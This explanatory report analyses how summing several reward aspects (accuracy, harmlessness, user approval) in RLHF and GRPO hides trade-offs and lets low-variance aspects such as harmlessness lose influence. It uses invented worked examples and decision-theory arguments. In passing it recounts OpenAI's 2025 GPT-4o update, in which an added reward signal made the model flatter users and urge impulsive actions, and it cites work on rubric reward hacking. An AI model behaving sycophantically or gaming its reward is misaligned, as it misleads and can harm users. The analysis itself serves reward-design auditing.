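# What a single summed reward hides about the separate aspects of model behaviour

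## How several judgements of a response become one reward

A large language model is a program that generates text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or safe. They then train it on its own answers. The model writes a response, a scoring system rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. This later training is reinforcement learning, and the rating is the reward. When the ratings come from people, or from a second model trained to predict people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

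People want several things from an answer. Medical advice, for example, should be correct, should not lead anyone to hurt themselves, and should ideally be useful to the person who asked. Developers can score each of these qualities, or aspects, separately. But the usual training algorithms need a single number per response, so developers multiply each aspect's score by a weight and add up the results. Very different answers can therefore get the same total.

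Examiners have long added the marks for separate papers into one total. Psychometrics, the theory of measuring people by tests, developed partly to study what such totals conceal, including how much each paper really counts and how precisely the total measures anything. The algebra holds for any weighted sum, so it also applies to rewards, with responses in place of candidates and aspects in place of papers. That translation is derived here from the shared mathematics, though some parts of it also have published counterparts in work on rewards.

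### The training loop

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers written by people. Next, annotators look at pairs of responses to the same prompt (the text a user enters) and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The training assumes that the chance of people preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

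P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. In the last stage, reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores and a penalty that grows as the model being trained drifts from its starting point. Researchers call this model the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

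Developers can score responses with rules as well as reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using both. For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known solution. For programming, the developers run the code against test cases. A further rule checks that the reasoning is inside the prescribed tags. For general questions, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The preferences in the helpfulness pairs came from another DeepSeek model, so they reflect human judgement only indirectly.

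For open-ended tasks that no rule can check, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model judge applies to each response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge returns a yes or no for every criterion, and criteria with negative weights mark things a response should avoid. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this flexible approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

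The training loop is the same regardless of who or what scores the responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses according to the reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. In choosing signals, the company considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

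### The weighted sum

Suppose a designer scores K aspects and writes r₁, r₂, …, r_K for a response's scores. This list is the response's profile. The designer then chooses a multiplier for each aspect, its nominal weight, and adds:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

The result R is the composite, and from this point on the training algorithm works with R alone.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on agents that search for evidence and write research reports, uses a typical composite reward. It weights a rubric score at 0.5, format at 0.2, citation quality at 0.2 and search use at 0.1. The rubric score is already a weighted average over criteria, each of which a judge marks from 0 to 4, so the final reward is a sum that contains another sum. DeepSeek used a simpler reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, adding accuracy and format with equal weight.

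These choices can matter a good deal to users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Training had included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, and the update included several other changes, so outsiders cannot work out how much the added signal contributed.

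### From composite to advantage

A composite of 6.9 means little on its own. It might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage: how much better a response scored than the comparison responses, which sets how strongly training reinforces it. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

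Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

Here Rᵢ is the composite of response i, mean(R) is the group's average composite, and sd(R) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the composites spread around that average. The update makes every word of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm also caps how much the policy can gain by changing in one update, and it keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

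*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs so many samples per prompt because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same prompt.

Under GRPO, only the ratios between the reward weights affect the advantage. Doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, which leaves it unchanged. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) requires the weights to add up to one and DeepSeek's equal-weight sum does not, but this makes no difference under GRPO.

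### An invented example

The invented figures below illustrate the checks in an audit. A designer scores one policy's responses to the same prompt from 0 to 10 on accuracy, harmlessness and user approval.

| Aspect | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| User approval | 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 |

The variance of an aspect is the average squared distance of the responses' scores from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in the same points as the scores. Accuracy has a variance of 1, harmlessness 0.25 and user approval 9, so their standard deviations are 1, 0.5 and 3 points. The responses therefore differ much more in how much users like them than in how harmless they are.

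Covariance extends the idea to two aspects. To compute it, we multiply each response's difference from the average on one aspect by its difference from the average on the other, then average these products over all responses. The covariance is positive if responses that score high on one aspect tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. Its size depends on the spread of both scores, which makes it hard to interpret. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

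In the example, accuracy has a correlation of 0.1 with harmlessness and 0.2 with approval. Harmlessness and approval have a correlation of −0.3, so the responses that users like tend to be somewhat less safe. Multiplying each correlation by the two aspects' standard deviations gives their covariance.

| Pair of aspects | Correlation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.1 | 0.05 |
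| Accuracy and approval | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Harmlessness and approval | −0.3 | −0.45 |

These quantities matter because an aspect's effective weight, meaning its real influence on the composite, depends on spread and correlation as well as on its nominal weight. *Decomposer* (2026) notes the effect of spread, and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of correlation.

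The last column of the first table concerns measurement error, the part of a score that comes from the scoring rather than the response. A judge shown the same response twice may well give it two different marks. Psychometrics treats an observed score as a true level plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in the true level. A reliability of 0.5 for harmlessness means that half of its already small variance is noise. *RAR^2* (2026) splits rubric scores in much the same way, into stable differences between responses and the judge's noise within a response, and bases its definition of rubric reliability on that split. This is one of the published links between the two fields.

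A reliable judge can still be wrong. A judge that favours whichever response it reads first may do so consistently, and repeating the question in the same order would not expose the bias. DeepSeek guarded against this by asking its judge about each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and averaging the results. Similarly, the figure of 0.9 for user approval means that the score captures approval precisely, but approval may still not be worth rewarding.

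### Where information can disappear

The training loop can lose information about the separate aspects at three points: when the designer adds the scores, when the algorithm normalises the sums within a group, and when the update averages over prompts.

Take the addition first. One response has the profile (9, 2, 9), in the order accuracy, harmlessness, approval. It is accurate and popular, and dangerous. Another has the profile (7, 7, 6.5), which is decent throughout. Their composites are:

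0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.5 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 6.9

0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 3.5 + 2.1 + 1.3 = 6.9

The first response scores five points lower than the second on harmlessness, which lowers its composite reward by 1.5. Its higher accuracy and approval scores add 1.0 and 0.5, so the two composites are equal. We can see how this affects training by putting both responses in a group of four.

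| Response | Profile | Composite | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2, 9) | 6.9 | +1 |
| B | (7, 7, 6.5) | 6.9 | +1 |
| C | (6, 6, 5.5) | 5.9 | −1 |
| D | (5, 7, 6.5) | 5.9 | −1 |

The average composite is 6.4, and every response scores 0.5 above or below it. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 (dividing by the number of responses, as Shen and colleagues do), and the advantages are plus or minus one. Training reinforces the dangerous response A exactly as strongly as B, and it discourages D, which is dull but as safe as any other response in the group.

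Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *BalCapRL*, a study of models that write image captions. If developers add the rewards before GRPO normalises them, then against any fixed set of competing responses, GRPO gives the same advantage to all reward profiles with the same sum. This holds for any choice of weights. Whether it does harm in a given case depends on whether the designer would accept five points of harmlessness in exchange for two of accuracy and two and a half of approval.

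A response like A would also be unusual in the example. If harmlessness averages 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, at most about one response in a hundred can score as low as 2. An aspect with a small standard deviation can therefore still include a few very bad failures.

The next step can lose more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that normalising within the group can turn different sets of rewards into identical advantages.

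The averaging over prompts is less visible because it happens after each response has its advantage. GRPO's objective averages over questions as well as responses. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-R1*, each step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. A policy can become less safe on a few prompts while the average reward rises because of the other prompts in the batch.

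DeepSeek assigned each general question to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and gave the response only that dataset's reward. No single response therefore had its harmlessness weighed against its helpfulness. The weighing took place across prompts, because both kinds of question trained the same policy. An auditor who looked only at the recorded rewards, response by response, would find no trade-off. To find one, the auditor would also have to run the safety model on the answers to the helpfulness questions and the helpfulness model on the answers to the safety questions.

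## Decide whether a sum can express the intended trade-offs

An auditor should first ask whether any set of weights could express the trade-offs the designer wants, because if none could, tuning the weights will not help.

The claim that a weighted sum is inadequate needs a different argument from the claim that any single number is, though critics of summed rewards often conflate the two. A designer could, for instance, reward each response with its lowest aspect score. That reward is a single number, but no weighted sum reproduces it, so an objection to sums may not apply to it.

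### One exchange rate everywhere

A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one aspect trades for another. With the example's weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0.2 for approval, one more point of approval always makes up for losing 0.4 points of accuracy or two thirds of a point of harmlessness. The rate is the same whether a response is almost perfectly safe or could poison somebody.

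Medical researchers use the same kind of sum to study how patients weigh benefits against side effects. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* applies such a sum to the stated preferences of 560 people with multiple myeloma, who compared hypothetical treatments by their chance of a year without progression and their risks of toxicity. As under GRPO, only the ratios between the weights matter. Before adding the attributes, the model puts each on a scale where higher is better, which a reward designer can also do.

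A designer could replace each harmlessness score h with 10 × √(h/10). Moving from 2 to 3 would then add about 1.0 to the converted score, while moving from 8 to 9 would add only about 0.5. The exchange rate between harmlessness and the other aspects would depend on how harmless the response already is, which is often what a designer wants. But a point of approval would still add 0.2 to the composite whether the response is safe or dangerous. As long as the composite is a sum of separate contributions, reshaping the individual scales can't make the value of approval depend on harmlessness.

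### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

A sum with positive weights is a compensatory rule because a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. A conjunctive rule instead requires every aspect to reach its own minimum. If the minimum is 5 on each aspect, the profile (9, 2, 9) fails and (7, 7, 6.5) passes, although both have a composite of 6.9.

No weights can reproduce this conjunctive rule. The profile (5, 5, 5) passes, so it must outscore (10, 4.9, 10), which fails on harmlessness. That requires the weight on harmlessness to be more than 50 times the other two weights combined. But (5, 5, 5) must also outscore (10, 10, 4.9), which fails on approval. That requires the weight on approval to be more than 50 times the other two combined, and the two requirements cannot both be met.

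A single number can still express the rule that every aspect must meet its minimum. The designer gives 1 to responses that pass and 0 to the rest. To rank the responses that pass, the designer can give them their weighted sum instead of 1. Aspects then compensate for each other only when all of them meet their minimums.

### The additive-independence test

Few designers will have a rule as clear-cut as that. Decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices systematically, has a more general test. It comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Raiffa and Keeney set out in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). The theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the decision maker always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. According to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*,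 the theory permits adding up the attributes only if they are additively independent.

Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define attributes as additively independent when the decision maker is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same chances on each attribute considered separately. In other words, the decision maker does not care which good things come together. This condition holds if and only if the utility is a sum of functions that each depend on one attribute.

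Applying the test to rewards is this report's own inference. The example uses two invented policies whose responses all score 7 on accuracy. Each profile lists scores for accuracy, harmlessness and approval, in that order.

| Policy | Half of its responses | The other half | Average composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | (7, 9, 9) | (7, 2, 2) | 6.25 |
| Crossed | (7, 9, 2) | (7, 2, 9) | 6.25 |

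Under both policies, half the responses are harmless and half are popular. The policies differ only in whether the harmless responses are the popular ones. A weighted sum gives both policies the same average reward, whatever the weights and however the individual scales are reshaped. A designer who fears that people may follow dangerous advice because they like it will prefer the policy whose harmless responses are the popular ones, but can't express that preference through any choice of weights.

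People have such preferences in both directions. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average utility is 2. An even chance of having both or neither raises the average to 2.5, even though the chances of health and of wealth are each still one half.

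Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, found the opposite pattern when he offered people even-chance gambles for bundles of petrol and minced beef. They tended to prefer gambles with balanced bundles to gambles with extreme ones, even when each amount was equally likely in both gambles. The effect was strong and did not depend on how he asked the question. His subjects also tended to favour whichever gamble they had earlier matched against a standard, a bias that no traditional model explains. Stated preferences are therefore unreliable, and a designer would do well to repeat the questions in a different form.

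Sums can approximate people's overall judgements well. Von Winterfeldt reports that in earlier experiments without risk, additive models usually correlated with those judgements at above 0.8. One explanation is that sums approximate other rules well when the judgements contain some error and more of each attribute is always better, whatever the levels of the others. That last condition can fail for rewards. For example, accuracy improves a harmless response but makes instructions for making a poison worse. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so a sum that fits typical responses may still fail on those the policy learns to produce.

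### Single numbers that are not sums

A designer who fails the test does not have to give up on a single number. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a multiplicative utility as the main alternative to an additive one. For two aspects it takes a simple form, which *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* uses to weigh a cancer drug's efficacy against its toxicity. With harmlessness h and approval a rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), it is:

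u = k_H h + k_A a + (1 − k_H − k_A) h a

The last term, the interaction, is zero when k_H and k_A add up to 1, which leaves an ordinary sum. If k_H is 0.5 and k_A is 0.1, the interaction has a coefficient of 0.4. Raising approval from worst to best then adds only 0.1 when the response is as harmful as possible, but 0.5 when it is as harmless as possible. If we treat the scores of 9 and 2 in the table as best and worst, the matched policy has an average utility of 0.5 and the crossed policy 0.3, so the reward now reflects the designer's preference.

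To find k_H, the designer imagines a response that is perfectly harmless but completely unpopular, and compares it with a gamble between a response that is best on both aspects and one that is worst on both. k_H is the probability of getting the best response at which the designer finds the two options equally attractive. A similar question gives k_A. Keeney shows that both forms need the same information, so neither is harder to set up. He applied the theory to the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. He thought the resulting function represented her preferences reasonably well.

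Both forms assume utility independence, meaning that preferences among gambles on one aspect do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. The poison example violates this, because the designer wants more accuracy in one case and less in the other. A more general function can handle it, such as one that credits accuracy only above a minimum level of harmlessness. A single number per outcome can also represent the preferences of people who, unlike the matched-policy designer, would rather combine good with bad. *Multiattribute utility satisfying a preference for combining good with bad* shows that if these people also prefer more of every attribute to less, their utility should be a weighted average of exponential functions.

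### Balance in each response or balance on average

The designer also has to decide whether to balance each response or the policy's average. Suppose a third policy, the steady one, produces only responses with the profile (7, 5.5, 5.5), which gives it the same average on each aspect as the other two policies. If the designer cares about the lowest score in a profile, there are two ways to apply that rule.

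| Policy | Average composite | Lowest of the three averages | Average of each response's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6.25 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Matched | 6.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Crossed | 6.25 | 5.5 | 2 |

If the designer averages before scoring, the three policies look identical. Half the responses from the crossed policy strongly favour one aspect at the expense of the other, and half do the reverse, so the two aspects have equal averages. Scoring each response before averaging reveals the difference.

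Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, explain when to score each outcome before averaging and when to average first. A patient choosing a treatment cares about their own cure and side effects, and gains nothing from a good average across other patients, so we should score each outcome first. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can accept an occasional terrible journey if the route is quick on average, so we can average first.

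Harmlessness is usually like the patient's case, because safe answers to other people don't help the person who receives a dangerous one. The cost of running the model is more like the commuter's case. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the designer sums before averaging or after, so a designer who uses one may never notice that there was a choice to make.

Separate charts of average accuracy, harmlessness and approval would not help an auditor here either, because they don't show which scores occur together in the same response. The correlation between harmlessness and approval is 1 under the matched policy and −1 under the crossed one. In the running example it is −0.3, so that policy is somewhat closer to the crossed pattern.

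### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated this more generally. They call a single-number reward a scalar and a list of separate rewards a vector.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. To minimise hunger, for example, a squirrel needs to perceive nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned sophisticated Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk.

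Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis is mainly a claim about where abilities come from. They distinguish it from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that a scalar reward can represent every goal. They also suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If so, a model's abilities are weak evidence that its designer chose the right reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a scalar reward may suffice for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that intelligent agents constantly face conflicting objectives, and that building powerful AI around a scalar reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They regard vector rewards as more general, since a scalar is a vector of length one.

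One technical objection to combining scores into a single reward applies only to sums. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally accurate, with harmlessness and approval scores of (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5). Neither lopsided response beats the balanced one on both aspects. But for any positive weights that add up to 1, the weighted sums of the two lopsided responses total 11, so at least one of them scores 5.5 or more. The balanced response always scores 5, so it never ranks first. If the two scores are multiplied instead, it ranks first with 25, against 18 for each of the others.

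A policy that alternates between the lopsided responses averages 5.5 on both aspects, which is better than 5 on both. A designer who cares only about averages should therefore be satisfied with the sum. The objection matters for a designer who wants each response to be balanced.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one aspect takes absolute priority and the others only break ties. This is true in general, but a sum can do it for individual responses with whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The sum 121 × harmlessness + 11 × accuracy + approval ranks them lexicographically, because the lower-priority terms add up to at most 120. The same sum fails for averages, which can differ by less than one point. An extra 0.01 in average harmlessness adds only 1.21, so two extra points of average approval outweigh it.

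When does a suitable scalar exist, then? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer with five conditions on the designer's preferences, and they provide a computer-checkable version of the theorem. Four come from classical utility theory:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to declare them equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
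- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which one the designer prefers.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that adding the same step before two possible continuations must either leave the strength of the preference between them unchanged or shrink it by a fixed factor. This allows the rewards for each step to add up to the right total. A designer who gives one reward for a whole response needs only the first four conditions.

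Ordinary requirements can violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose a designer wants the highest average approval, provided that average harmlessness is at least 6. Policy A averages 6 on harmlessness and 5 on approval. Policy B averages 5 on harmlessness and 8 on approval, so it misses the limit and the designer prefers A. Now suppose A and B each answer only half the prompts, and a third policy, which averages 9 on harmlessness and 5 on approval, answers the other half. The mixture with A averages 7.5 on harmlessness and 5 on approval, and the mixture with B averages 7 and 6.5. Both meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the mixture with B. Independence forbids this reversal, so no scalar reward can express the designer's preferences.

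A minimum for each response is easier to express because the designer can give a low reward to every response below it. But any finite penalty still permits some failures if the gains elsewhere are large enough. If a designer would not accept even a tiny chance of a lethal answer in exchange for more approval, their preferences violate continuity.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a scalar Markovian reward can express a task with several objectives only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from a few trivial cases, this rules out lexicographic priorities, maximising the worst objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

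This result depends on Skalse and Abate's definition of expressing a task, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one desired policy the best, a Markovian reward could express any task whose desired policy always takes the same action in the same situation. They choose the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect ones correctly too. Their choice seems right for language models.

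The other definition reconciles the theorem with the multiplicative utilities above. It makes an objective a function of each aspect's expected total, or average, under a policy. The theorem therefore rules out a single reward for "maximise the lowest of the averages", but not for "maximise the average of each response's lowest score", which can't be calculated from those averages. A designer who scores complete responses can use each response's lowest score as its reward.

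The same distinction applies to risk. Skalse and Abate describe a designer who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. They prove that step-by-step Markovian rewards cannot in general express this kind of caution. But with one reward per response, the designer can take the square root of the score, which makes the guaranteed option worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7 on average. The designer faces the original problem again in long conversations when rewarding each turn but caring about the total.

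Richer ways of stating goals have their own drawbacks. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of them and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more modestly that designers should know what they may be giving up when they write a reward function.

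### What a non-linear number still loses

A well-chosen non-linear reward can separate (9, 2, 9) from (7, 7, 6.5) and favour the matched policy over the crossed one. But it is still a single number, which causes three problems.

The most obvious problem with using the lowest score as the reward is that it hides which aspect failed. Responses scoring (9, 2, 9), (2, 9, 9) and (7, 2, 2) all receive 2, so we can tell that something is badly wrong but not whether the response is dangerous, false or merely unpopular. The reward also doesn't rise when the policy improves any aspect except the weakest.

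Thresholds can make an agent's choices more sensitive to estimation errors. Ding and colleagues tested learning algorithms on a small game in which an agent must deliver goods between planets as quickly as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time. One strategy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Another succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5. If the agent overestimates the faster strategy's success rate by three percentage points, that strategy appears to meet the threshold, so the agent prefers it. Under a single ordinary reward, such a small error usually does little damage because the agent can only confuse options of similar value, but near a threshold it can lead the agent to choose a strategy with a very different balance of speed and reliability.

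Finally, a designer who keeps only the single number cannot easily change the trade-off later. Suppose a company decides after an incident to use weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The two responses that both scored 6.9 would now score 5.5 and 6.95. The company can compute these new scores in seconds if it stored the profiles, but not from the old composites alone.

Stored profiles do not update the model, however, because the old weights have already shaped its behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that learn from the whole vector and prepare for several trade-offs at once, so they can switch quickly when the goal changes. A model trained on one composite reward has no alternatives ready, so its designer would have to retrain it.

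## Measure how much each aspect influences the sum

The nominal weights set how many points on one aspect offset a point lost on another, but they do not determine how much each aspect affects which responses score highest. If every response in the running example scored 7 on harmlessness, that aspect's weight of 0.3 would add 2.1 to every composite and leave the ranking unchanged. Harmlessness would also have no effect on any advantage under GRPO, and raising its weight to 0.9 would change neither the ranking nor the advantages.

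Psychometricians measure an aspect's real influence by its effective weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces this measure to work by Stanley and Wang around 1970.

### From nominal to effective weights

The variance of the composite is its covariance with itself. Writing out one of the two copies as a sum gives:

Var(R) = w₁ Cov(r₁, R) + w₂ Cov(r₂, R) + … + w_K Cov(r_K, R)

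Each term belongs to one aspect. Dividing it by the total gives that aspect's effective weight:

eᵢ = wᵢ Cov(rᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The effective weights always add up to 1. To find an aspect's covariance with the composite, we take its covariance with every aspect, including itself, multiply each by that aspect's nominal weight, and add. For accuracy in the running example:

Cov(accuracy, R) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.635

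The same calculation gives 0.010 for harmlessness and 1.965 for approval. The composite's variance is therefore 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.3 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 1.965 = 0.7135, and its standard deviation is about 0.84.

| Aspect | Nominal weight | Covariance with composite | Effective weight | Part–whole correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.445 | 0.75 |
| Harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
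| User approval | 0.2 | 1.965 | 0.551 | 0.78 |

The part–whole correlation in the last column is the correlation between an aspect's score and the composite that contains it.

Approval has the smallest nominal weight but the largest influence, because its scores are three times as spread out as those for accuracy and six times as spread out as those for harmlessness. Harmlessness has almost no influence. Its own variance adds only 0.3² × 0.25 = 0.0225 to the variance of the composite, or about 3%. Its covariance with accuracy adds another 0.0075, but its negative covariance with approval subtracts 0.027, leaving a net contribution of 0.003.

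A small change in the weights can make the covariance of harmlessness with the composite negative. If the designer raises the weight on approval from 0.2 to 0.23 and leaves the others alone, the covariance falls to −0.0035. Responses with higher composites then tend to be slightly less harmless, even though harmlessness still has a positive weight.

The covariance between two aspects belongs to both, and the effective weight formula splits their joint contribution equally by convention. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the composite's variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. An auditor should therefore treat the effective weight as a useful way to divide the variance and also look at the covariances behind it.

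### Why standardising does not restore the stated weights

Standardising each aspect before adding, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives every aspect the same spread. In the example, this changes the effective weights to about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, which puts accuracy first and approval last, as the designer intended.

The numbers still differ from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, mainly because variance grows with the square of a multiplier, which exaggerates the differences between the weights. Even if the three standardised aspects were uncorrelated, their effective weights would be about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Correlations between the aspects account for the rest of the difference.

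Equally weighted aspects can influence a sum unequally when some of them are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores academics on research, teaching and administration, standardises the three scores and weights them equally. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and research correlates with neither, research has an effective weight of only 0.23, against 0.39 for each of the others. Good teachers also tend to score well on administration, so those two scores reinforce each other. Similarly, a single reward for accuracy could have less influence than its weight suggests if a designer adds it to separate rewards for helpfulness, friendliness and user approval that correlate with one another.

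### What the first step of training changes

Effective weights describe scores that already exist, but they also have a direct connection to training. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(εR), where ε is a small positive number, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Responses with high composites become a little more likely. The new mean of aspect i is:

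E[rᵢ exp(εR)] / E[exp(εR)]

Here E means the average under the old policy. When ε is small, exp(εR) is approximately 1 + εR, and the mean of the aspect moves at the rate

E[rᵢR] − E[rᵢ]E[R] = Cov(rᵢ, R)

If ε is 0.1 in the running example, average approval rises by about 0.20 points, accuracy by 0.064 and harmlessness by 0.001. Multiplying each change by the aspect's nominal weight gives its contribution to the composite, which rises by about 0.071. Approval contributes 55% of that gain, accuracy 44.5% and harmlessness 0.4%. An aspect's effective weight is its share of the initial gain.

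*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the main step for any single behaviour. The ideal solution to the usual RLHF objective is exactly this kind of tilt, which strengthens as the penalty for drifting weakens. Under a weak tilt, the average of any behaviour shifts by approximately the strength of the tilt times the behaviour's covariance with the reward. The paper applies this result to sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. This report extends the result to every aspect of a sum, which connects it to the psychometric effective weight.

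The connection holds only near the start. For stronger tilts, Shapira and colleagues replace the reward in the covariance with its exponential, which gives far more importance to the highest-scoring responses. Rare responses with extremely high rewards can then reverse the direction in which a behaviour shifts. The spreads also change as the policy learns, so an auditor has to remeasure the effective weights during training.

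#### Covariances within prompts

Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, the covariances have to be computed within each prompt's responses. Pooling responses across prompts can reverse their sign. Suppose a policy gives two responses to an easy prompt, with harmlessness and approval scores of (9, 8) and (8, 9), and two to a difficult prompt, with scores of (5, 4) and (4, 5). Across all four responses the correlation is 0.88, because both scores are higher on the easy prompt. Within each prompt it is −1. Training can't replace a difficult prompt with an easy one, so only the conflict within prompts affects what the policy learns.

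*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's advantage has the same denominator for every response in a group, so dividing by it doesn't change the relative weights of the rewards. In the paper's example of four responses and three rewards, the variance of the third reward alone is 91% of the variance of the total. Adding its covariances with the other two gives it an effective weight of about 0.93, both before and after the division.

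The denominator does affect how much each prompt counts. To get a figure for a whole batch, an auditor can calculate wᵢ Cov(rᵢ, R) / sd(R) for each prompt, average the results over prompts, and convert the averages into shares. Prompts then count in proportion to the standard deviation of their composites rather than the variance. The choice of denominator can matter in practice. CorrGRPO changes only the denominator, and it raised average pass rates on four coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on model size.

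The auditor will also need many responses. With a group of 16, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.26, while the part–whole correlation of harmlessness in the example is 0.02. Distinguishing 0.02 from zero would take roughly 7,000 responses, but the auditor needs far fewer to show that the correlation is much smaller than the designer intended.

#### A policy that can move freely

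The derivation assumes, as Shapira and colleagues do, that the policy can raise or lower the probability of each response independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Some aspects are also easier to learn than others.

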